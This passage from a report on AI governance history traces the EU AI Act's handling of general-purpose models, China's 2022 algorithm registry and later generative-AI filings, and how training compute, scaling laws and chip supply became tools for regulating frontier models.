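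Use-based regulation also relies on officials who already know the field. A medicines regulator understands clinical evidence and a data protection authority understands privacy, and both have legal powers and experience of the companies they oversee. A new AI agency would have to learn about medicine, finance, transport and every other field AI affects. Rules about uses can also survive a change of technique, because they depend little on how the software works. A law against discriminatory hiring, for example, applies to both a neural network and a written checklist.

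Regulating uses also leaves research largely alone. The Council's 2022 text excluded "any research and development activity regarding AI systems" from the Act. Under such a rule, a university or start-up can train any system it wants and deals with the regulator only when it has a product. An experiment that never leaves the laboratory usually poses little risk, and requiring paperwork for it would mostly burden people who were not going to harm anyone.

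These arguments are still good for most AI products, but relying on existing regulators has drawbacks. The British department's own paper listed overlaps, gaps and unequal powers among the regulators. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office could fine companies that broke data protection law, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not fine those that broke equality law. The penalties a company faced would therefore depend partly on which regulator handled its case.

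Section 4.2 also slightly reduced research freedom, since it required reports on training runs before the models were put to any use. If training itself creates something dangerous, for instance because thieves could steal the weights, a rule that applies only once there is a product takes effect too late.

### The case for regulating models

Suppose 500 companies build products on one language model, and the model sometimes reveals private information from its training data. Under purely use-based rules, each company would have to discover the fault separately, and none could properly repair it, because they did not choose the data and usually cannot retrain the model or even inspect its weights. The developer could fix the problem once for everybody. This argument requires only that many businesses share a supplier, not that any dramatic forecast about AI is correct.

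A second argument is about danger more than division of labour. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons for special rules on the most capable models:

- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them before release.
- It is hard to stop people misusing a model once it is widely available.
- Models can spread quickly, for example if a developer publishes the weights, after which nobody can reliably recall them.

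All three make it hard to regulate AI by its intended purpose. A developer cannot list a use it does not know its model has, and a person who wants help making a weapon will not register as the provider of a high-risk system. Use-based rules work best on identifiable businesses that want to obey the law.

Anderljung and colleagues did not want to replace use-based rules. Their proposal left out narrow models, even dangerous ones. They mention a drug-discovery system that, when researchers instructed it to look for toxic molecules, identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They thought more targeted regulation would suit this system better because its danger is foreseeable from its purpose. They argued for model-level rules only for models whose uses nobody can list in advance.

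Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the 24 authors, so the usual doubts about companies that ask for regulation are a reason to be careful about the details of what they proposed. But businesses and governments that would be customers of those developers also made the argument about shared suppliers.

The opposing view is that a developer cannot sensibly answer for every use of a product with thousands of uses. BusinessEurope, a federation of European business associations, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" (BusinessEurope, 2022). It issued the statement on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. If risk comes from the use, a model that writes birthday poems should not have to meet the obligations of a medical device just because someone might connect it to one. This argument is persuasive against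 applying all the rules for high-risk uses to every model, but less persuasive against duties that only the developer can perform, such as documenting the training data or testing for dangerous abilities.

### From exclusion to duties, 2021–2022

Researchers at Stanford University named these models "foundation models" in a 2021 report, and gave BERT, DALL-E and GPT-3 as examples. Anderljung and colleagues quote their definition, which covers models "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to many tasks. In self-supervision, the model learns by predicting missing parts of the data, such as the next word, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

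Like the Stanford definition, the AI Act of 2024, as quoted by the European Commission, describes general-purpose models as using "self-supervision at scale". The 2023 executive order's definition also mentions broad data and self-supervision. Such specific shared wording is fairly good evidence that the drafters knew the Stanford definition, directly or second-hand. That definition described what to regulate but gave no metric, since "at scale" could mean any amount.

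The EU reached the same result differently. Ministers from the member states amend and approve legislation in the Council of the EU. A different government chairs the Council every six months and writes compromise drafts. The Slovenian government wrote the first one for the AI Act, *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November 2021. It added an Article 52a, under which selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself create duties under the Act. The accompanying explanation, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), was that such a system should not be treated as having an intended purpose.

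This followed directly from the Act's design. The rules applied to a system because of its purpose, so they did not cover a system with no fixed purpose. The duties would begin when another company gave the system a high-risk purpose, and would fall on that company. A ten-person firm that built a CV-screening tool on top of GPT-3 would have been responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen, while OpenAI would have had no duties under the Act.

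The French government reversed the rule six months later. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, put duties on the provider of any general-purpose system that others might use in a high-risk way. Providers would have to:

- manage risks, meet standards for their training data, and make the system accurate, robust and secure;
- write technical documentation and keep it available to the authorities for ten years;
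- check their own compliance before sale and monitor the system afterwards;
- give companies building high-risk products the information they needed to comply.

For these purposes, the draft defined "intended purpose" as possible use. This moved responsibility from the company that chose the use to the company that made it possible. The draft left out the Act's requirements for human oversight and automatic logs, presumably because the company running the finished product can better provide both.

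It also left large gaps. A provider could avoid the new duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt. In EU law these are generally companies with fewer than 250 employees and limited revenue, so a start-up with 100 staff could have trained an enormous model without taking on any of these duties. A compute threshold, by contrast, covers a company of any size if its model is large enough.

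The Czech government, which took the chair in July 2022, softened the text. The requirements would still apply to general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the likely effects and adopted a further legal act adapting the requirements to such systems. It would have up to 18 months after the AI Act entered into force to do this. The clause letting providers exclude high-risk uses stayed in. The Council thus accepted that developers should have duties but postponed deciding what they were.

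EU ambassadors unanimously approved this version on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's release, and ministers adopted it on 6 December without reopening it. General-purpose AI was therefore not added to the bill in response to ChatGPT.

The articles on general-purpose AI in these three Council drafts do not mention training compute or the number of parameters. They define the systems by functions such as speech recognition, translation and question answering, so a modest translation program could fall into the same category as GPT-3. The French draft's stated reason was "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", which is the argument about suppliers. It did not mention biological weapons or systems that evade human control, the concerns behind section 4.2. The argument about suppliers gave no obvious reason to single out the few largest models, because a small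 supplier can leave its customers just as helpless.

Under the three grades of origin, the French draft is a worked-out proposal for duties on developers of general-purpose AI, including statutory language. It is not even a precedent for a compute threshold. Section 4.2 cites none of the Council texts.

### What changed in 2023

The European Parliament confirmed its position on 14 June 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024). That position included an article on foundation models, which negotiators spent the autumn trying to reconcile with the Council's version. Before the fourth round of talks, the Council still listed foundation models and their oversight among the unsettled topics. The two sides reached a political agreement in December.

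| Text | Duties on the developer of a general-purpose model or system | What triggered them |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None specific to general-purpose AI | An intended purpose on the high-risk list |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | None, unless the developer gave the system a regulated purpose | Another company's choice of use |
| French draft, May 2022 | Most of the high-risk requirements, plus help for customers | Possible high-risk use |
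| Council position, December 2022 | High-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them | Possible high-risk use |
| Political agreement, December 2023 | Documentation, information for customers, a copyright policy and a summary of training content; more for models with "systemic risk" | Generality of the model, with training compute as one test for the higher tier |

The biggest change was from systems to models. According to a recital in the final Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The agreement gave models their own rules. Developers could no longer avoid these rules by forbidding high-risk uses in the instructions, and the main duties were in the law itself instead of a later act.

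The second tier, with its 10^25 threshold, was also new, and it introduced the argument about danger that the 2022 drafts had left out. But the negotiators relaxed the rules for open-source developers. The Council's 2022 definition had explicitly included open-source systems. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from the last days of the talks, exempted freely published models from some duties.

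*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the EU AI Act, connects the Act's general-purpose rules with the rapid spread of generative AI. This is right about the rules' final form but not about the first duties, which the French government had drafted before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. ChatGPT and its successors made it much harder to leave the details for 18 months. They also changed minds in Britain, where the government had promised to regulate uses and not the technology. Less than two years later, in *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, it made a case for binding requirements on the few organisations developing highly capable general-purpose systems.

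The Act leaves most AI systems to national authorities, but during the negotiations the Council of the EU concluded that rules for general-purpose models would require more centralised oversight by a new AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The duties on these models were a later addition to the bill. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, they took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the original date for most of the high-risk rules.

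Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The boundary between models and uses still causes disputes. In April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) was negotiating over whether the AI Office or national authorities should supervise an AI system when one company had developed both the system and the model inside it.

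## Did China's 2022 algorithm registry come first?

China opened a compulsory register of algorithms in March 2022, while European governments were still negotiating over general-purpose AI and 20 months before President Biden signed the executive order. Companies had to tell the government what their algorithms did, what data they had trained them on and how safe they judged them to be. But the register was for products such as news feeds and delivery apps, and whether a company had to file depended on its service's influence over the public, not on how much computation it used.

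### Who had to file

Four Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the rules on 31 December 2021. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (English translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) lists five kinds of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. A program that matches food orders with couriers belongs to the last kind.

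Providers have to file only if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which means roughly that people could use them to spread opinions or to organise. The rules do not define either phrase, and they set no minimum number of users. Under another article, regulators must grade providers by factors such as their number of users, the type of content and the importance of the data they handle, but the article does not list computation.

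A provider must submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication within 10 working days of launching a service. If the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. The provider must then show the number on its website or app. Formally, this is registration rather than licensing, because the service is already running and the only stated ground for refusal is missing documents.

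A company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,600 to $16,000 in early 2022. That is trivial for a company like Tencent. The authorities can also suspend updates to the service, which would hurt a news app far more.

### What one public filing reveals

The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022. They came from 24 companies, according to the law firm Linklaters, and all were for consumer services. The regulator's list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), shows that 17 of the 30 personalised what users saw. Four filtered searches or content, four ranked items, three dealt with deliveries and two were classed as generating content. One of those two, a tool from the video app Kuaishou, used a generative model to restyle users' pictures and videos, so the registry included generative AI before ChatGPT was released.

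Entry 7 is the "hot search" algorithm of Weibo, a social media platform. It produces a list of trending topics that very many people in China see. The entry gives the algorithm's type (ranking and selection), the company, the products that use it and a filing number. It also has a one-sentence description of the algorithm's purpose, which is to pick out popular content and rank it using data on what users search for, discuss and share.

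A longer public description adds a formula. As Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, report, the algorithm adds up three kinds of popularity and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient":

score = (search + discussion + dissemination) × interaction coefficient

An invented example shows how little this description reveals. One topic has popularity figures of 600,000, 200,000 and 200,000 and a coefficient of 0.5, so it scores 500,000. Another has half as much popularity on every measure but a coefficient of 1.2, so it scores 600,000 and ranks higher. The coefficient decides the order here, but the filing does not explain how Weibo calculates it, or how and over what period Weibo measures popularity. Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed the description.

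The formula also has no term for human editing, although providers must, under the same rules, set up "manual intervention" and promote mainstream values in places such as hot-search lists. Tencent discloses more in its entry for news headlines, where it says it ranks stories through "intervention strategies", but it doesn't explain what these are.

Other filed algorithms are just as opaque. 阿里云盘, Alibaba's online storage service, has published a notice about the algorithm that scans users' files for forbidden material, including pornography and "feudal superstition". According to the notice, the system grades each file by the estimated likelihood of a violation and handles the grades differently. The notice gives no thresholds or error rates, so users whose files are removed learn little about why.

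### What only the regulator sees

The companies had to tell the government more than this. Sheehan and Du, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, found much of what is known about these unpublished disclosures in the registry's user manual, which anyone could download. One screenshot shows a page where companies must name every open-source and self-built dataset used to train the model and state where the data came from. They must also declare whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information.

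On another page, the company must upload its security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual does not define security. Because much of the regulation is about controlling information, Sheehan and Du thought the assessment might deal mainly with censorship, but it could also cover the misuse of generative models or attacks designed to fool an algorithm. Other sections have titles such as "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual does not show the questions they contain.

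Sheehan and Du concluded that the state did not appear to get direct access to the algorithms or their code, though some observers believed that the companies were handing over the algorithms themselves. A Bloomberg report carried by Caixin, *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022), warned that the filings might compromise corporate secrets but added that the regulator was asking only for basic information for the time being.

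It is also unclear how much officials could do with what they received. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. Sheehan and Du still thought the registry was a useful start, because officials who had known almost nothing about these systems could now see what to ask for next. The CAC did ask for much more once chatbots arrived.

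### When filing became approval

The first extension took effect in January 2023 and covered "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for software that generates or alters text, speech, images and video. Both the companies that supply the technology and those that offer it to the public must file, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI law. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for the products it sells to businesses.

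Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. On paper they changed little, since they referred companies back to the filing procedure of 2022. In practice the regulator built a second and much tougher system alongside the first. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together how it worked from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. (Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter.)

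A company usually began with the ordinary filing, which was largely a formality. If its product was a public chatbot or image generator, it then had to submit a longer set of documents, including a list of blocked keywords and the questions it had used to test the model. It also had to create accounts for officials to try the model before release. If the officials disliked the answers, the company retrained the model and the officials tested it again, sometimes for several rounds. Nobody outside the process knew exactly what the officials tested, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected political content to be the top priority.

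Scholars disagreed about whether to call this licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, thought that regulators had turned registration into something more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The evidence in Bit Wise favours Sheehan's view on public generative AI, because officials could keep a product offline, but Zhang's description fits the original registry better. Bit Wise's sources contradicted one another on some details, such as whether provincial officials ran their own tests or only forwarded documents to Beijing, but not on the main point that the new procedure was harder and involved direct testing.

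Chinese legal scholars also disagree about the status of the older filing. 刘 (2025) argues in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that this disagreement has made the system harder to apply, and proposes treating a filing as a factual record.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so we don't know how many companies the tougher procedure has stopped. The Chinese technology site 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed the process. The rest had not necessarily failed, since sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned a public release. A company also cannot formally fail, because it can keep changing its model and trying again.

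By August 2024, 190 models had completed the process. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 on 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler procedure for products that use a model someone else has already filed. These figures count only generative AI, so they do not continue the series that began with 30 algorithms in 2022. Foreign companies file too. Apple Intelligence was among seven AI services for phones listed in an official announcement in July 2026, reproduced in Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

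The original filing website closed on 9 November 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026) announced that a single filing system would replace it, covering generative AI, recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services.

### The registry and section 4.2

Both governments made companies report on their own AI systems, including the results of their own safety checks. Almost everything else was different.

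| | China's registry, as it began in 2022 | Section 4.2 of the US order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Algorithms in online services for users in mainland China | General-purpose models and large computing clusters |
| Trigger | Power to shape opinion or mobilise people, with no figure | Dangerous abilities, with interim thresholds in operations |
| Timing | Within ten working days after launch | Before and during training |
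| Content | Purpose, type of algorithm, datasets, personal data, security self-assessment | Training plans, protection of the weights, red-team results |
| Secrecy | A short public entry, with the rest for officials only | Reports to the government, with no public register |

The American order would have required a laboratory to report an enormous model even if only its own researchers used it. The Chinese rules would not have, because they apply to services for users. A news app with a simple ranking formula could have been covered by the Chinese rules but not the American order. The Chinese trigger suits a government worried about what people read and whether they organise, because a small program in a popular app can affect both more than a huge model in a laboratory. It would not have helped American officials who wanted to know about dangerous models before anyone finished training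 them.

Secrecy also had a different purpose in each system. The public part of the Chinese registry lets users check that a service has filed, and the rules require officials to protect any trade secrets in the non-public part. The American order gave the public no comparable way to check filings, and the information it covered was more sensitive.

The registry had a worked-out version of only one of the five parts to trace, the duty to report. The registry had been running for well over a year when officials drafted the order, but to copy it into section 4.2 they would have had to devise a metric, a number and a new list of questions. The tougher procedure for generative AI is closer to the licences that senators discussed in May 2023, but it took shape only that summer. An April draft of the Chinese rules did mention a security assessment, so a well-informed witness could have known that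 China was considering something similar.

### Did American officials use it as a model?

Those who proposed compute thresholds and licensing in 2023 could easily have read about China's registry. Carnegie published Sheehan (2022), *China’s New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn’t Be Ignored*, on 4 January 2022, and the English translation of the rules appeared on 10 January. In December 2022 Sheehan and Du recommended that policymakers in other countries learn from the registry. Another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, translated a commentary from the Chinese regulator, *规范算法推荐 发展科技法理*, which calls the rules "the first of its kind in the world".

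Even so, there is no documented link between the registry and the American proposals. The executive order does not mention the registry, and no drafter or congressional witness is known to have cited it as a model. This is weak evidence that the registry had no influence, because an American official who borrowed from a system built partly for censorship would have had good reason not to say so.

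The contents of the two forms are better evidence. The most distinctive requirement in the Chinese manual was a list of every training dataset and its source, which section 4.2 did not require. The main American requirements, about planned training runs and the theft of model weights, do not appear in the known parts of the Chinese form. Even where two forms overlap, both may draw on an earlier source. Sheehan and Du compare the registry with "model cards", short public descriptions of a model's data, uses and performance that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto had proposed earlier. An American official who wanted companies to document their models could have started from those. On the present evidence, the registry is only a precedent for compulsory reporting on AI.

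## How did training compute become something to govern?

Training compute played no part in the AI agencies that legal scholars designed, the European rules on AI uses or the registry that Chinese officials set up. The metric in section 4.2 came from people who were thinking about hardware, and their earliest proposals were to ban fast chips. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers worked out how to measure the computation used to train a single model and what that amount predicts, and policy writers began to ask how governments could track it. None of the main works from before 2023 made a fixed amount of training compute a legal trigger.

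### Restricting chips

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Most concerned the design of the machine or the oversight of researchers, but two concerned chips.

Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, had proposed a moratorium on faster computers. He reasoned that a small team anywhere might write an intelligent program, but that nobody could make an advanced chip in a garage. He compared chips to plutonium, since governments control plutonium and a bomb is relatively easy to build once someone has it. Existing machines might already be fast enough to run an intelligent program, so ideally he wanted to make new processors weaker and destroy the old ones. He thought a 10-megahertz processor with one megabyte of memory, about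 what a desktop computer had in 1990, could run nearly everything useful except games with elaborate graphics.

Officials could have turned Berglas's proposal to restrict hardware into law, but it would have applied to every office and hospital computer in order to stop a few laboratories. Berglas later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed such restrictions would work.

The other proposal came from *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Branwen concluded that a coalition of states could slow progress in computing by regulating chip factories, and that a rival would struggle to build one in secret. Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. Twenty could manufacture at an old standard of 130 nanometres, but only five at 20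 to 22. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and could use 60 megawatts of power. In December 2010, a voltage dip of less than a tenth of a second at one Toshiba factory cut that quarter's world output of flash memory by an estimated 7.5%. Branwen did not argue that states should slow computing in this way, and he was considering how to delay the emulation of human brains in software, not the training of models.

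Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected such proposals because they knew of no general-purpose technology people had given up for good. They were more open to regulating research. They argued that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect, though some writers thought AGI would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapon.

In 2013 it was unclear whether hardware would be the bottleneck. The fastest supercomputer could perform about 10^16 operations per second, which was between the two estimates for the human brain that the survey quotes, 10^14 and 10^17. If either estimate was right, powerful enough machines already existed or soon would, only the software was missing, and a limit on new chips would come too late.

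### Measuring a single model

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Hwang (2018) complained that people writing about AI policy mentioned the growth of computing power only briefly. A 2016 White House report, for example, listed more powerful computers as one of three causes of recent progress and said little else about them. Hwang argued that hardware also affects who can build AI, where they can use it and which governments have a say. In 2015, about three-quarters of the world's advanced chip-making capacity was in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China.

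Hwang also observed that training a model and running it can require different hardware. A phone that recognises faces has to save power, but the data centre that trained the model does not. A rule about training can therefore leave ordinary devices alone, which makes it much narrower than Berglas's moratorium. Hwang did not draw that conclusion in his discussion of specialised chips. He did note that American law already required government review before anyone exported computers above a set performance to certain countries, but that threshold applied to the speed of a machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) credits him as one of the first to highlight the importance of compute for governing AI.

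OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) introduced the metric two months after Hwang's paper. In it, Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei, whom Altman had thanked for comments on his 2015 blog post, considered and rejected the speed of one chip and the capacity of the biggest data centre. They thought the number most likely to correlate with the power of the best models was "the amount of compute that is used to train a single model". They added that algorithms and data are difficult to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable".

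They also explained how to count it, using AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as an example. One method is to count the operations in the model:

1.2 million images × 90 passes through them × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations

Multiplying the 2 by the 3 gives the 6 in the language-model formula, where the two factors arise for the same reasons. The other method estimates compute from the hardware. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two chips, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieved a third of that speed, the total is again about 5 × 10^17 operations.

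The European Commission now accepts essentially the same two methods, though Hernandez and Amodei aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. So by 2018, anyone who wanted to write a compute threshold had a unit for training compute and a way to estimate it.

The post's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, showed training compute growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind announced in 2017. That would put AlphaGo Zero at about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, half as many as GPT-3 used.

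An appendix listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, which took about 8 × 10^18 operations to train in 2017. A threshold set to cover the largest training runs of the day would have excluded it. That doesn't matter for finding dangerous models, because the original transformer was only a translation program, but it matters more if governments want early warning of where the field is going.

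In the post, OpenAI urged people to start addressing safety and malicious use, and in an addendum it suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic research. It did not propose a threshold or any other rule.

### How fast was it growing?

OpenAI's best-known finding was that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It originally gave the figure as 3.5 months, according to the wording quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. OpenAI also first compared this trend with a Moore's law doubling time of 18 months, which would have produced 12-fold growth over the same period. It later changed the doubling time to two years and the growth to sevenfold.

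Other researchers collected more data and made a bigger correction. In 2021 Lennart Heim reported a doubling time of 6.2 months between 2012 and mid-2021. In February 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, including Heim, put it at 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. Part of the difference may come from how each group chose its models. OpenAI had picked well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time", which tends to make growth look faster. Sevilla and colleagues included systems that were highly cited, historically important or record-breaking, whether or not they were unusually large.

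The difference looks small but compounds quickly:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (2018 estimate) | 11.5 times | 205,000 times | 11 months |
| 5.7 months (2022 estimate) | 4.3 times | 1,500 times | 19 months |
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 1.4 times | 5.7 times | 6 years 8 months |

If a regulator set a threshold at ten times the compute of the largest existing model, a developer would cross it in under a year on the 2018 estimate, perhaps before the rule was in force. The regulator would have a year and a half on the 2022 estimate.

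People also disagreed about what the trend meant. OpenAI presented it as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, replied that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. A large part of his case was that the trend would soon have to stop. If recent progress had depended on enormous increases in compute, it should slow when those increases end.

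OpenAI's own figures support Garfinkel on the arithmetic. The company estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars and that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. If compute per model grew 11.5 times a year while the price of computing halved every two years, the hardware cost of the largest runs would grow about eightfold a year. Starting from $5 million, it would pass $1 trillion in about six years. Growth did slow, as the later estimates show, but his argument was not enough to predict how capable models would become before the growth stopped.

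### From measurement to prediction

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which the European Commission cites for its 6 × N × D formula. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln(p), so a probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 50% gives 0.69.

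Averaged over a large body of text, the loss fell with training compute along a smooth curve:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute, and the relationship holds if the developer chooses a suitable model size and has enough data. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. The gains are small but very regular. Some of the trends in the paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 continued the compute trend later that year with only small deviations.

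Developers could now use a model's planned training compute to predict its overall performance, which a rule about future models needed. Evidence published in 2020 indicated that a threshold in operations would measure something about a model's performance, as well as the effort spent training it.

The scaling laws predict average performance, but a regulator cares about particular abilities. Regulators can't tell from an 11% improvement in predicting text whether a model can now write working malware. Researchers reported in 2022 that some abilities appeared suddenly as models grew, even while the loss declined smoothly. The scaling laws are therefore a good reason to look most closely at the models trained with the most compute, but they don't identify an amount of compute at which models become dangerous.

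Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with bigger budgets to put most of the increase into more parameters, but in March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that data should grow just as fast. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D formula, Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10^23 operations and Gopher 5.0 × 10^23. A rule based on compute would therefore have treated the two models as nearly equal, whereas one based on parameters would have rated Chinchilla, the better model, at a quarter of Gopher's size.

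### Buchanan's triad

Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology took this research to people who worked on national security. His August 2020 paper, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, described data, algorithms and computing power as the three inputs to machine learning. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* the same month argued that policymakers were paying too much attention to data and not enough to computing power.

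Buchanan was answering a popular argument that China would have the best AI because its population of over a billion and weak privacy protections would give it the most data. But data about one task is often useless for another, and some systems produce their own. AlphaGo Zero, for example, had learned only from games it played against itself. Hwang had also written about computing power as a substitute for data. Buchanan concluded that the United States should concentrate on chips, where it and its allies had a large lead, and that it had more to gain from restricting chip-making equipment than from hoarding data.

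Data still mattered (Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens), but Buchanan's stronger argument was that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms, because anyone can copy a dataset or read a published algorithm, while a chip can be in only one place at a time.

Buchanan later became special adviser on AI in the Biden White House. His role is a direct personal connection between the literature on compute and the administration that wrote section 4.2, but not a documented link. These essays were about competition between countries and did not suggest that an American company should report its own training runs.

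### From prediction to monitoring

Several works from 2020 to 2022 dealt with letting outsiders know what AI developers were doing, which section 4.2 later tried to achieve.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues asked how a company could prove its claims about its AI systems to people who had no reason to believe it. They made three proposals about hardware: industry should add security features to AI chips, at least one laboratory should measure the computing power used in a single project very precisely, and governments should fund more academic computing so that researchers could check companies' claims. The measurement proposal was the closest to section 4.2, because a duty to report compute works better if companies know how to account for it. But the paper proposed only a voluntary trial, followed by a report on whether others could use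 the same methods.

In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that law-making was too slow to keep up with AI, and that governments should build their own capacity to measure what AI systems could do and how they were affecting society. Altman had wanted an agency whose first task was to observe progress. Whittlestone and Clark developed that idea much further, including pilot projects. They focused mainly on capabilities and impacts, and did not use an amount of compute to decide whom the government should watch.

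Heim connected monitoring with compute more directly in a series of posts in autumn 2021, summarised in *Transformative AI and Compute*. The series described the compute available for the final training run as a significant driver of more capable AI, alongside algorithms and data. Heim argued that compute was unusually governable because it takes up physical space, uses a lot of energy and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Governments could therefore use access to compute to favour developers who took safety seriously. This was a precedent, in the sense used earlier, for regulating AI through compute, but it did not propose a numerical threshold or a specific duty.

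In a February 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems going back to the 1950s. They found that compute had doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also identified a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the same date. The paper did not propose a regulatory threshold, but anyone choosing one could now look up which models it would have covered.

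### Four properties of compute

By 2024 these arguments had become a standard list. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models.

Compute is *detectable* because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. A cluster at the order's threshold would contain about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. At up to 700 watts each, the chips would draw as much as 35 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company.

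Compute is *excludable* because a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip or a cloud company can close an account. Developers cannot withhold model weights in this way once they have published them. The United States relied on compute being excludable in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

Training compute can be quantified, as Hernandez and Amodei pointed out in 2018. Officials can compare two training runs by a single number, but there is no agreed way to say that one algorithm is twice as good as another.

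The fourth property is a *concentrated supply chain*. A few companies dominate the design of AI chips, their manufacture and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Branwen had made this argument about chip factories by 2013.

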